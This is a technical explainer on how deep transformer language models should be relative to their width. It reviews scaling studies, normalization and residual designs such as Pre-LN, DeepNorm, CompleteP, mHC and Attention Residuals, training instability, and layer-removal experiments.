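Fahim and Karim also propose a critical depth, beyond which more layers raise the loss. They approximate it as 2.43 times the natural logarithm of the width, which gives 23 layers for GPT-3. Their own larger models contradict this formula. The best three-billion-parameter model had 40 layers, but the formula gives 19 for its width, and the best seven-billion-parameter model had 32, but the formula gives 20. The claim that GPT-3 is about four times too deep therefore has little support, even if their deepest models really were too deep.

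In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in much smaller models. They tested 152 shapes across twelve parameter budgets, from 300,000 to 50 million. The models read text one byte at a time, so they needed almost no embedding parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest budget to 20 at ten million parameters and 40 at 50 million. In the fitted trend, depth grows as the parameter count to the power 0.46 and width to the power 0.27, so larger models should become deeper relative to their width.

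### What the rules imply at frontier size

A fourth rule comes from theory and falls between these extremes. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) starts from the idea that limited width and limited depth each add a separate term to the loss:

loss from model size = *a* / *d* + *b* / *L*

The constants *a* and *b* measure how much each limitation hurts. With the parameter count fixed at 12 × *L* × *d*², the sum is lowest when

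*d* / *L* = *a* / (2*b*)

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same at every size, and both dimensions grow as the cube root of the parameter count. The formula also shows why the curve is so flat near its minimum. At a fixed parameter count, doubling the depth from its best value raises the sum by only 11%, and halving it raises the sum by 14%. These percentages apply only to the part of the loss that comes from limited model size, so the effect on the total loss is smaller.

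Part of the evidence for this formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) fits their losses as a sum of separate width, depth and data terms. But McLeish and colleagues point out that most models in earlier scaling studies have about the same ratio of width to depth. If width and depth nearly always grow together, it is hard to tell from the losses which one caused an improvement.

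The next table applies all four rules to dense models. The constant-ratio rule uses GPT-3's width-to-depth ratio of 128, so it necessarily matches GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters.

| Rule | Layers at 1B | Layers at 175B | Layers at 1T | Largest model trained for the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim's critical depth | 19 | 25 | 27 | 7B |
| Levine and colleagues | 40 | 80 | 95 | 0.6B |
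| Constant ratio | 17 | 96 | 172 | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 126 | 1,350 | 3,000 | 0.05B |

At a trillion parameters, the predicted depths differ by a factor of more than 100. Sun and colleagues say they are not offering a rule for large-scale training, so their trend is not a case for using 3,000 layers. Levine and colleagues' rule comes closest to what developers have built, but it is no better tested at that scale than the others.

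OpenAI changed the ratio of width to depth between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 XL's width was 33 times its depth, and with that ratio GPT-3 would have had about 235 layers. The published experiments don't show that such a model would have had a noticeably higher loss. They also provide little evidence about today's largest open models, which are mixtures of experts, because the main shape studies trained dense transformers. Low loss is a good reason to avoid a very shallow or very narrow model, but not to choose one hundred layers in particular.

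### Did the studies tune each depth fairly?

None of the five main studies reports searching for the best learning rate at every depth:

| Study | How it set the learning rate |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | By a formula based on the parameter count |
| Levine and colleagues | One schedule, with no tuning by depth reported |
| McLeish and colleagues | By a method meant to carry over between sizes and shapes, plus a second set of runs at half the rate |
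| Fahim and Karim | A peak rate of 0.0003 for every model |
| Sun and colleagues | One recipe, not tuned separately for each depth |

This matters most for *The Depth Delusion*. A single learning rate suits some shapes better than others, and if it best suits the middle of the range, the losses will form a U-shaped curve even if depth itself makes no difference. Fahim and Karim also trained each model only once. In one of their main examples, at a width of 512, the loss was 0.033 nats higher with 24 layers than with 16. But a 32-layer model did better than the 24-layer one, so the difference could easily be noise.

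The gaps in loss at the deep end of Fahim and Karim's one- and three-billion-parameter series are too large to dismiss as noise, but they could come from the learning rate. The safest reading is that very deep, narrow models do badly under an ordinary training recipe. Fahim and Karim note that techniques for stabilizing deep models might raise the depth limit.

Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion has a similar weakness. Their formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0003 for both the 6-layer and the 48-layer model, and they suspected that the best rate might also depend on width. Better tuning could have widened or closed the 3% gap in loss. Levine and colleagues had much less noise, since the loss was stable to the third digit when they repeated 11 of their models three times. But if their deeper models needed a different learning rate, the crossing points and the recommended shapes would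 be wrong.

McLeish and colleagues made the most serious attempt to treat all shapes equally, so their finding that deeper models reach lower loss for the same amount of arithmetic deserves more weight than Fahim and Karim's opposite conclusion. However, they tested models of at most two billion parameters. They also found that conclusions about scaling can be fragile. In one analysis, the best parameter count grew as compute to the power 0.46, but the exponent rose to 0.80 when they used only the checkpoints from after the first 120 billion tokens.

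The best shape also depends on how the layers connect. *Depth Memory* (2026) used the DepthBench setup to compare the usual Pre-LN layout with two alternatives, LDM and HC. At 400 million parameters, LDM worked best in models of moderate depth and width. At 1.6 billion, its perplexity kept falling as the models became deeper and narrower, while HC stopped benefiting from depth. The learning rate is again a caveat, because DepthBench tuned it for each method at the smaller size but used the same one for all methods at the larger. Still, the result suggests that a given parameter count has no single best depth. CompleteP, a training method that adjusts its settings to a model's depth, also makes deep models more efficient.

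### Why the best shape depends on the task

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, studied a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. Each prompt contains input-output pairs that follow a linear rule, and the model must predict the output for a new input. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorize it. In their simplified transformer, each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a method that gradually improves an estimate.

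How much depth helps depends on whether the inputs have the same statistical structure in every prompt. If they do, the model can learn that structure in training and store it in its parameters. With enough examples in the prompt, a single layer then solves the problem perfectly, so more layers don't help. But this solution fails when the structure changes. If the structure varies between prompts during training, the model has to work it out each time, and more layers reduce the error even when the prompt contains unlimited examples.

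In this last setting, width and depth again contribute separate terms to the loss, but the terms can shrink at different rates. The best depth grows as a power of the width, and the power depends on the data. The model studied here is far simpler than a language model, with no feed-forward networks and a simplified form of attention. But the theory gives a plausible reason to doubt that one ratio of width to depth is best for everything. Recalling stored knowledge may need little depth, while working something out from the prompt may need more.

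According to McLeish and colleagues, Henighan and colleagues found a similar effect in practice in 2020: each kind of training data had its own best ratio of width to depth. The best ratio was about 5 for models trained on mathematics problems, whereas GPT-3's ratio is 128. A model of GPT-3's size with a ratio of 5 would have more than 800 layers. That ratio can't be assumed to hold for such a large model, but it suggests that mathematics favors depth much more than ordinary text does.

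### What the average loss can hide

These results support the objection that choosing a shape by its loss could miss a large gain in reasoning. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text probably don't require many steps of reasoning. Suppose that one token in a hundred does, and that extra layers double the probability the model gives to the right answer on those tokens. The average loss would fall by only 0.007 nats, far less than the variation between Kaplan and colleagues' repeated runs.

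Testing on other text only partly addresses this problem. Kaplan and colleagues compared models with about 1.5 billion parameters on books, Wikipedia and other sources, and found that depth had no effect on how well the models generalized. But these scores are also averages over ordinary text, so they could miss the same gain.

Tests of specific skills are more useful. In 2021, Tay and colleagues fine-tuned models, training them further on particular tasks. Depth had an unusually strong effect on the results, according to *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). McLeish and colleagues add that shape barely affected the same models' loss before fine-tuning, as one would expect if loss understates the value of depth.

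In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty and colleagues (2024) tested a more specific skill, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways, such as understanding a known noun in a grammatical role where it has never appeared before. They built three groups of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and within each group made the deeper models narrower to keep the parameter count the same. After training the models on ordinary text, they fine-tuned them on tasks that require new combinations.

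The deeper models generalized better, and their lower loss on ordinary text did not fully explain the advantage. However, the benefit of each additional layer shrank quickly. Petty and colleagues concluded that developers could make models shallower than usual without losing much performance. Their study supports the objection in principle but gives little reason to make models much deeper than normal, at least for small models and this kind of task.

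McLeish and colleagues found that depth helped more steadily on standard benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense with multiple-choice questions. Among three models with about one billion parameters and similar training compute, accuracy rose from 8 layers to 18 and again from 18 to 36. Groups of smaller and larger models showed the same pattern.

The deeper models also had lower loss, so this result doesn't show that depth helps in ways that loss doesn't measure. A single curve predicted average benchmark error from loss quite well across all the shapes. The points scattered around it more than in earlier work, which McLeish and colleagues attribute to the large differences in shape. Loss seems to reflect most of depth's effect on these benchmarks, though possibly not all of it.

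Evidence from larger models is sparse. Google compared two nine-billion-parameter models while developing Gemma 2, its 2024 family of open models, and the deeper one did slightly better across benchmarks. McLeish and colleagues complain that Google published few details of the experiment. They also cite the 2025 report on Falcon-H1, a family of models that combine attention with another kind of layer. A deep version with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat some models with three and seven billion, but comparing models of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of shape. In 2022, however, Brown and colleagues found some tasks on which shallow models beat deep ones with the same number of parameters.

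Depth has its clearest advantage in artificial tasks that require a model to keep track of something step by step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), cited by Bordelon and colleagues, studied regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize. One example is the set of all strings with an even number of ones. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that increasing depth is much more effective for such tasks than increasing width, and experiments confirmed it.

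## Keeping a deep stack trainable

Extra layers help only if training can make use of them. Researchers trained a transformer with 1,000 layers in 2022, so unstable training alone probably doesn't keep the largest models near one hundred, although Fahim and Karim's very deep, narrow models did badly under an ordinary training recipe. The Pre-LN layout made deep stacks much easier to train, but it also weakens the later layers, and much of the work since then has tried to fix this.

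### Gradients and the move to Pre-LN

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly. Software computes the gradients backward from the loss, starting with the last layer. To reach layer 1, the gradient has to pass through every layer above it, and each one can shrink or amplify it. If each of 96 layers shrinks the gradient by 10%, only 0.004% of it reaches layer 1, and if each amplifies it by 10%, it grows to about 9,400 times its original size.

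Residual connections, the plus signs in the layer formulas, reduce this problem by giving the gradient a direct path around each sublayer. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced them in 2015 for image recognition. They found that a plain 56-layer network did worse than a plain 20-layer one even on the training data, but they were able to train a 152-layer network that used residual connections.

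The original transformer of 2017 had residual connections, but it normalized the vector after each addition. This layout is called Post-LN. If *F* is a sublayer, either attention or a feed-forward network, then:

*y* = Norm(*x* + *F*(*x*))

The normalization sits on the direct path and weakens the gradient there. Suppose *x* and *F*(*x*) are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Their sum has a variance of 2, so Norm divides it by √2 to restore a variance of 1, and the gradient on the direct path shrinks by the same factor. After the 12 sublayers of a six-layer model, 1/64 of the direct-path gradient remains. After the 192 sublayers of a 96-layer model, about 10⁻²⁹ would remain. The total gradient does not fall this far because some also flows back through the sublayers themselves, but that part passes through a long series of weight matrices and is much less dependable.

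In 2020, Xiong and colleagues showed that Post-LN also produces large gradients near the top of the stack when training begins. Developers therefore had to start with a tiny learning rate and raise it gradually. Pre-LN, which OpenAI had already used in GPT-2, moves the normalization to the sublayer's input:

*y* = *x* + *F*(Norm(*x*))

Nothing now interrupts the direct path. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi team, writes the gradient at a given sublayer as the gradient at the top of the stack times a product of terms, one for each sublayer in between:

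(*I* + *J*₁) × (*I* + *J*₂) × (*I* + *J*₃) × …

*J* describes how a sublayer's output responds to small changes in the stream, and *I* is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets always gives one term equal to *I*, so part of the gradient reaches the bottom of the stack intact at any depth.

The difference is still large with modern training settings. *DepthBench* compares Pre-LN and Post-LN in 24-layer models that use an experimental form of attention called MoDA. At the same learning rate, the Pre-LN version finished with a loss of 2.764 and the Post-LN version with 3.842. Halving the learning rate lowered the Post-LN version's loss to 2.912, its best result.

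### Why later layers have less effect

Pre-LN normalizes each sublayer's input but not the residual stream. The stream grows with every addition, but the additions do not automatically grow with it, because each sublayer receives an input of standard size.

The simplest way to see the effect is to assume that the embedding and every sublayer's output have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to one another. Variances of unrelated quantities add up. The stream therefore has a variance of *n* when it reaches sublayer *n*, and a typical size of √*n*. The sublayer adds something of size 1, so:

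relative size of the addition = 1 / √*n*

If all the outputs instead point in the same direction, their sizes add up, so the relative size of the addition is only 1 / *n*.

| Sublayer | Last sublayer of a stack with | Addition relative to the stream, unrelated outputs | Addition relative to the stream, aligned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 layers | 29% | 8.3% |
| 64 | 32 layers | 12.5% | 1.6% |
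| 192 | 96 layers | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 layers | 2.2% | 0.05% |

The same arithmetic shows why a late layer approaches the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Norm divides the stream by its typical size σ, so a small change in the stream reaches the sublayer reduced by that factor. The sublayer's overall response is roughly

*I* + (1 / σ) × *F*′

where *F*′ is its response to a change in the normalized input. As σ grows, the second term fades and *I* remains.

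The growth also makes gradients uneven. If the outputs are unrelated, the *n*th sublayer multiplies the squared size of the gradient by about 1 + 1/*n* as the gradient passes backward through it. Over 192 sublayers these factors multiply to 193, so the gradient at the bottom is about 14 times as large as at the top. That is manageable compared with the exponential growth that Pre-LN prevents. The Kimi team saw a similar imbalance in a real 27-layer model, whose earliest layers had disproportionately large gradients.

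*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave the weakening of later layers its name. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism in models of 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, with the width fixed and the learning rate tuned at each depth. Deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were closer to the identity. Perplexity still improved slightly, from 13.72 with 12 layers to 13.47 with 32, but the deepest model had about 2.6 times as many parameters as the shallowest.

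The central theorem behind the curse, which Muhtar and colleagues restate, assumes that variance grows exponentially with depth, but they note that actual growth is slower. In a Pre-LN model, exponential growth would require later layers to learn ever larger outputs. The Kimi team did find that later layers learn larger outputs, which helps them keep some influence over a large residual stream.

Small additions can still add up. In the example with unrelated outputs, the last 48 of 96 layers supply half the final variance. Pre-LN therefore does not stop a deep model from training or make its upper half useless, though each new layer starts with less influence than the one before.

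Some common design choices already slow the growth in variance. Muhtar and colleagues found lower variance in models with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), longer training texts, attention that shares keys and values, or mixtures of experts. Most large open models now use the last two or something similar, so the curse may affect them less than it affects the small dense models in which researchers usually study it.

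### Rescaling the layers

DeepNorm returns to Post-LN and strengthens the direct path. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2022 in *DeepNet*. It multiplies the stream by a constant before each addition:

*y* = Norm(*a* × *x* + *F*(*x*)), with *a* = (2*L*)^(1/4)

It also multiplies the initial weights in parts of each sublayer by (8*L*)^(−1/4). With 1,000 layers, *a* is about 6.7 and these weights start at about a tenth of their usual size. A sublayer's first outputs are then tiny compared with the stream, so Norm barely shrinks their sum. By the arithmetic above for Post-LN, more than 99% of the gradient on the direct path survives all 1,000 layers at the start of training.

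Wang and colleagues trained translation models with up to 1,000 layers, half to read the source text and half to write the translation. On a test with 7,482 pairs of languages, a 200-layer model with 3.2 billion parameters beat an earlier 48-layer model with 12 billion by 5 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale for translation quality. The result shows that a very deep transformer can be trainable and useful. But translation models differ from today's language models, and the two models compared here differed in more than depth.

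The most prominent language model to use DeepNorm, GLM-130B from Tsinghua University in 2022, had only 70 layers. DepthBench later tried DeepNorm in models with 16 to 32 layers and 400 million parameters, and found no consistent benefit from making them deeper and narrower. DeepNorm was also sensitive to the learning rate, and training diverged at the rate that worked best for most of the other designs.

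*The Curse of Depth* proposed a simpler change, LayerNorm Scaling, which keeps Pre-LN but multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. The last layer of a 96-layer model then receives an input about a tenth of the usual size. If each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the final variance in the simple example falls from 193 to about 11. In the original experiments, perplexity fell from about 17.0 to 15.7 in a one-billion-parameter model.

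Why this works is less clear. In the simple example, the last layer's addition falls from 7% of the stream to about 3%, because the scaling shrinks the addition more than the stream. The benefit must therefore arise during training. A stream that grows less may allow larger updates, since DepthBench found that LayerNorm Scaling worked best with a learning rate five times that of ordinary Pre-LN. Even at that rate, LayerNorm Scaling did not make deep, narrow models better than models of ordinary shape.

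Another option, known as Peri-LN or Sandwich-LN, is to normalize each sublayer's output as well as its input, which limits how much any one sublayer can add. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) objects that the extra normalization slows training. It replaces normalization with a function that squeezes its input into a fixed range, which made training 1.6% faster than ordinary Pre-LN in a 16-layer model with one billion parameters. DepthBench found that Sandwich-LN, like LayerNorm Scaling, gained little from greater depth.

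CompleteP changes the training settings along with the size of each addition. Dey and colleagues introduced it in *Don't Be Lazy* (2025). It divides the output of every sublayer by the number of layers:

*y* = *x* + (1 / *L*) × *F*(Norm(*x*))

One training step changes all the layers at once, and these changes tend to push the final output in a similar direction, so they add up. If each layer's output changes by an amount *e*, the total change without scaling is about *L* × *e*, so a learning rate that suits 10 layers can be far too high for 100. Dividing each layer's output by *L* keeps the total change at about *e* at any depth. Developers can then find a good learning rate on a shallow model and keep it for a deep one. Without this scaling, the best learning rate changes with depth, which made many of the shape experiments hard to interpret.

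An earlier method divided by √*L* instead. The total change then grows as √*L*, and the learning rate has to fall by the same factor to compensate. In a very deep model, each layer's weights barely move from their random starting values, so the layer learns only a linear adjustment. Dey and colleagues call this lazy learning.

In models with more than 100 layers, training with CompleteP took 12 to 34% less compute to reach the same loss than training with the best earlier method, and the savings were larger in the deepest models. Some of the apparent penalty for depth in ordinary experiments therefore comes from poor settings. However, the models had at most a few billion parameters, and CompleteP made deep, narrow models more competitive without making them clearly better than ordinary ones.

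### Hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes four streams in both the 43-layer Flash model and the 61-layer Pro model. Each token in the Pro model carries four vectors of 7,168 numbers. A sublayer still works on one vector of ordinary width, so the extra streams add little arithmetic.

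If *X* holds the four streams, then each sublayer updates them as follows:

new *X* = *B* × *X* + *C* × *F*(*A* × *X*)

*A* mixes the four streams into one input for the sublayer. *C* sets how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives, and *B* mixes the old streams with one another. The model computes all three from the current contents of the streams, so they can differ from token to token. One stream might keep an early result while others accumulate later ones.

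The weak point is *B*, because it sits on the direct path that Pre-LN had kept clear. Each sublayer multiplies the signal by another *B* matrix. If each of the 122 sublayers in a 61-layer model amplified the signal by 7%, the total gain would be more than 3,800-fold. DeepSeek addresses this problem in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*. A summary of the paper by the AI education site DAIR.AI reports gains of up to 3,000 and a sudden rise in loss after about 12,000 training steps.

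DeepSeek's solution, mHC, restricts *B* to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix can redistribute what is in the streams but cannot amplify it. The product of any number of these matrices has the same property, so this holds at any depth. To produce one, the software makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

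The result is only approximate, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) warns that the errors can accumulate across layers. If every sublayer had an error of 0.1% in the same direction, the total after 122 sublayers would be 13%, far less serious than the original problem.

A more important drawback is that repeated mixing makes the streams alike. If each of two streams keeps 90% of its contents and takes 10% from the other at every sublayer, the difference between them shrinks by a fifth each time and is down to about 1% of its original size after 20 sublayers. DepthBench measured this effect in trained models with four streams. Signals that had passed through the whole stack behaved as if there were about 1.5 independent streams under mHC, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 under unrestricted hyper-connections.

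This may explain why the restricted version, mHC, benefits less from depth. In DepthBench's 400-million-parameter models, unrestricted hyper-connections lowered the loss from 2.729 with 16 layers to 2.699 with 32, and the loss kept falling up to 70 layers. With ordinary Pre-LN, the loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. mHC had its lowest loss at 24 layers. Unrestricted hyper-connections were less reliable, however. Gradients exploded in one 500-million-parameter run, and the benefit of depth was no longer clear at 1.6 billion parameters.

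DeepSeek tested mHC on models with up to 27 billion parameters before adopting it in V4, according to Raschka. Z.ai has since used the four-stream version in GLM-5.3-Flash. For a company training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, a method that is stable at 61 layers is more useful than one that might benefit from 200 layers but could fail partway through training.

### Attention Residuals in Kimi K3

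Moonshot's Kimi team took a different approach and gave each sublayer access to the separate outputs of all earlier ones. In an ordinary stack, sublayer 100 receives a single sum in which earlier contributions are mixed together with equal weight. With Attention Residuals, it receives a weighted average:

input to sublayer *n* = *a*₀*v*₀ + *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₙ₋₁*v*ₙ₋₁

Here *v*₀ is the token's embedding and the other *v*'s are the outputs of the earlier sublayers. To set the weights, the model normalizes each *v* and takes its dot product with a vector learned for sublayer *n*. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, as ordinary attention does for positions in the text. Because the sublayer's input is a weighted average, it does not grow with depth. A late sublayer can also retrieve an early result directly, however much other layers have added since.

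Storing every output takes a lot of memory when many processors share the training of a large model. The Kimi team therefore developed a block version that sums the outputs within each of about eight groups of layers and applies attention only to those sums. It adds less than 4% to training time and less than 2% to the time to generate text.

The team compared the versions in five sizes of MoE model, with 12 to 17 layers. The block version consistently lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats, and at the largest size it matched an ordinary model that used 25% more compute. The settings had been chosen to suit the ordinary model, so the comparison was, if anything, slightly unfair to the new method. In one test with 16 layers:

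| Design | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Pre-LN | 1.766 |
| Earlier outputs combined with fixed learned weights (DenseFormer) | 1.767 |
| mHC | 1.747 |
| Block Attention Residuals | 1.746 |
| Full Attention Residuals | 1.737 |

The fixed-weight result suggests that access to earlier layers is not enough unless the weights depend on the token. Access to distant layers also matters. When sublayers could use only the last eight outputs and the embedding, the loss was 1.764, almost the same as without the method.

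The team then trained a 27-layer model with 48 billion parameters, three billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size of the layers' outputs stayed bounded instead of growing through the stack, and the gradients became more even. Accuracy rose from 36.9% to 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 73.5% to 74.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but did not change on MMLU-Pro. The gains tended to be larger on tasks with several steps of reasoning. One would expect this if later layers made better use of earlier results, but one pair of models is limited evidence for that.

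Another developer has reported similar gains. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 nats and raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 4.9 percentage points.

The Kimi team also checked whether the method favors deeper models. At a fixed budget, the best ratio of width to depth fell from about 60 to 45, which means roughly 21% more layers. The same change would take a 61-layer model to about 74 layers. The team cautions that this isn't a recommendation for deployed models, because deeper models respond more slowly.

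DepthBench found that the full version benefited more from depth. Its loss fell steadily from 2.751 at 16 layers to 2.718 at 32, while the block version did best at 20. Before the first group of layers was complete, the block models gave almost no weight to what the layers had just computed and repeatedly used the embedding instead. This affected 8 of the 32 layers in the deepest model tested. The block version uses fewer resources and so suits large-scale training, but it lost much of the benefit of depth, as mHC did.

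Kimi K3 has 93 layers and uses the block version of Attention Residuals. Moonshot says K3's design and training changes together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, so Attention Residuals can account for only part of that gain. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes their effect on quality as small but consistent.

### Loss spikes and the cost of a failed run

Instability in a large training run usually appears as a loss spike, in which the loss jumps within a few steps after falling slowly for weeks. Sometimes the loss recovers on its own. In worse cases it stays high or keeps rising, and the developer has to go back to a saved copy of the model and change something before continuing.

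The loss spiked about 20 times while Google trained its largest PaLM model, which had 118 layers, even though Google limited the size of each gradient. Engineers restarted from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no spike when Google trained on them from a different saved copy of the model, so the data alone was not the cause. Spikes seem to require a particular combination of data and model state, which makes them hard to predict from smaller experiments.

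Massive activations, individual numbers in the residual stream that become far larger than the rest, are another warning sign. They cause trouble partly because training software stores many numbers in low-precision formats to save time and memory. In the common BF16 format, the next number after 256 is 258. If an entry in the stream is 256 and a layer adds 0.9, the sum rounds back to 256, which erases the layer's contribution to that entry. Byun and colleagues link the growth of such values to depth in Pre-LN models.

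Depth is only one source of instability. DeepSeek had notable trouble with spikes while training V4 despite using mHC, and going back to a saved copy did not prevent new ones. It traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routers seemed to make worse. It remedied them by capping certain values inside the experts and, after a spike, temporarily choosing experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. The second measure slowed training by about 20% while active. *DeepSeek-V4* acknowledges that nobody fully understands why either measure works.

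Moonshot, by contrast, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). K2 has the same depth (61 layers) and width as V4-Pro. Moonshot used an optimizer called MuonClip, which prevents attention scores from becoming too large. A developer therefore can't judge the risk of spikes from the layer count alone.

By a rough calculation, millions of dollars and months of computing are at stake in a large training run. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for V3 took 2.66 million processor hours, which it priced at $2 each. V4-Pro has 1.3 times as many active parameters and trained on 2.2 times as many tokens. At V3's efficiency, its run would take about 7.9 million hours and cost $16 million. On the 2,048 processors DeepSeek used for V3, it would take more than five months.

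Developers rarely lose a whole training run, because they regularly save copies of the model. But if the architecture causes the problem, going back a few hundred steps won't fix it, and they may have to start again with a different design. The lost months can matter more than the money when competitors release new models every few weeks.

Small tests only partly reduce this risk. Unrestricted hyper-connections worked well in small models but failed in larger ones. Many other improvements fail to carry over, as the title of *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) indicates. The risk is another reason to reuse a proven layer count, though it is a stronger reason to keep changes small than to choose any particular number.

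### How far stability limits depth

Stacks of several hundred layers are trainable, at least in small models. Kaplan and colleagues trained a 207-layer language model in 2020 with ordinary Pre-LN, and DeepNorm reached 1,000 layers two years later. If stability alone set the limit, the largest models would probably have become much deeper after these results, but they did not.

The evidence doesn't rule out a stability limit at frontier scale. The 1,000-layer models had a few billion parameters, and problems such as V4's spikes may appear only in much larger models and longer runs. Someone would have to train a very large model with several hundred layers to find out, and few are willing to try because a failed run would be so expensive.

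The newest remedies have not led to unusual depth either. DeepSeek stayed at 61 layers when it adopted mHC. Moonshot went to 93 with Attention Residuals, but it probably did not need the method to go that deep, since Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.5 were already about as deep with ordinary residual connections.

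## Testing whether added layers do useful work

A stack that trains smoothly can still contain many layers that contribute little. A designer can check by removing or reordering layers in a trained model, or by measuring what each layer adds to the residual stream. In ordinary Pre-LN models, many layers past the middle mostly make small corrections to the next-token prediction. Those corrections still matter for some tasks, particularly mathematics. Models trained or built differently can depend more on their later layers.

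### Removing layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models with 32 to 80 layers. To choose a block, they compared the vector *x* that enters it with the vector *y* that leaves it, using the angle between them:

distance = (1 / π) × arccos( (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| × |*y*|) )

If the angle is small, the block hardly changes the vector's direction. The next layer normalizes its input, so removing the block would barely change the vector that layer works with. Gromov and colleagues removed the block with the smallest distance and then, in some tests, briefly trained the shortened model so the remaining layers could adjust, a step they call healing.

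As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed at first, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score for guessing among four answers. The drop came after removing 45 to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama 2 70B could therefore lose almost half of its 80 layers before accuracy collapsed. The most dispensable blocks were usually deep in the stack, but the final layer was essential. Removing the deepest layers before the final one worked almost as well as removing the most dispensable block, provided healing followed.

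Multiple-choice accuracy understates the damage from removing layers, because the right answer only has to rank above three others. Even after healing, the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers. Performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, also fell as soon as they removed any layers. They suggest that early layers hold much of a model's knowledge, while deeper ones matter for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

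Removing layers can also overstate how much they contribute, because the remaining layers were trained with them in place and some of the damage comes from the mismatch. The test can understate a layer's contribution when two layers do the same job, since removing either one looks harmless even though the model needs one of them.

### Changing the order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, kept the layers but changed how the model ran them. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and did no further training. The first and last few layers had to stay in place. Judged by the median score on five benchmarks, these changes to the middle layers did progressively less damage:

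1. replacing them all with copies of the center layer
2. skipping them
3. giving them all the same input and averaging their outputs
4. running them in reverse order
5. running them in random order
6. running them side by side as in the third test, but three times in a row

Running layers in the wrong order is thus better than skipping them. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, and the middle layers seem to use a common format, so a layer can make some use of a vector from an unexpected place in the stack. But the layers do differ, since repeating one of them was worse than skipping the whole group.

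The third test bears most directly on depth because it runs the middle layers side by side, so none of them can build on another's result. Scores fell gradually on four of the benchmarks, which means that much of the work behind those scores does not depend on a long chain of steps. Scores on GSM8K fell much more steeply. Running the parallel group several times restored part of the chain and improved the results. The best number of rounds grew with the number of layers in the group.

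### Measuring what each layer contributes

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, as it processed ten GSM8K problems. The ratio fell sharply around the middle of the stack and rose again only in the last few layers, as one would expect from the growth of the stream in Pre-LN models.

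The direction of the layers' outputs changed at about the same place. Most layers in the first half had outputs pointing against the residual stream, which removes information from it, while most in the second half had outputs pointing along it, which strengthens what is already there. This measure can miss new information that a layer adds while it removes or strengthens existing information.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on later layers and almost none on the model's computation at later positions in the text. But it changed the prediction at the current position about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers are therefore useful, but each works largely on its own, and the model seldom reuses their results.

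Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern, so around 60 of its 126 layers may do little except adjust the next-token prediction. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also covers smaller Llama models and the Qwen 3 family, and its conference version adds OLMo 2. Qwen 3 32B was a partial exception. Its early layers seemed to collect information at each position separately, and the model began combining information across positions only around layer 40.

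Researchers use the logit lens to find where refinement begins. They take the vector after an intermediate layer, apply the model's final output step to it, and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions began to converge on the final one near the middle of the stack.

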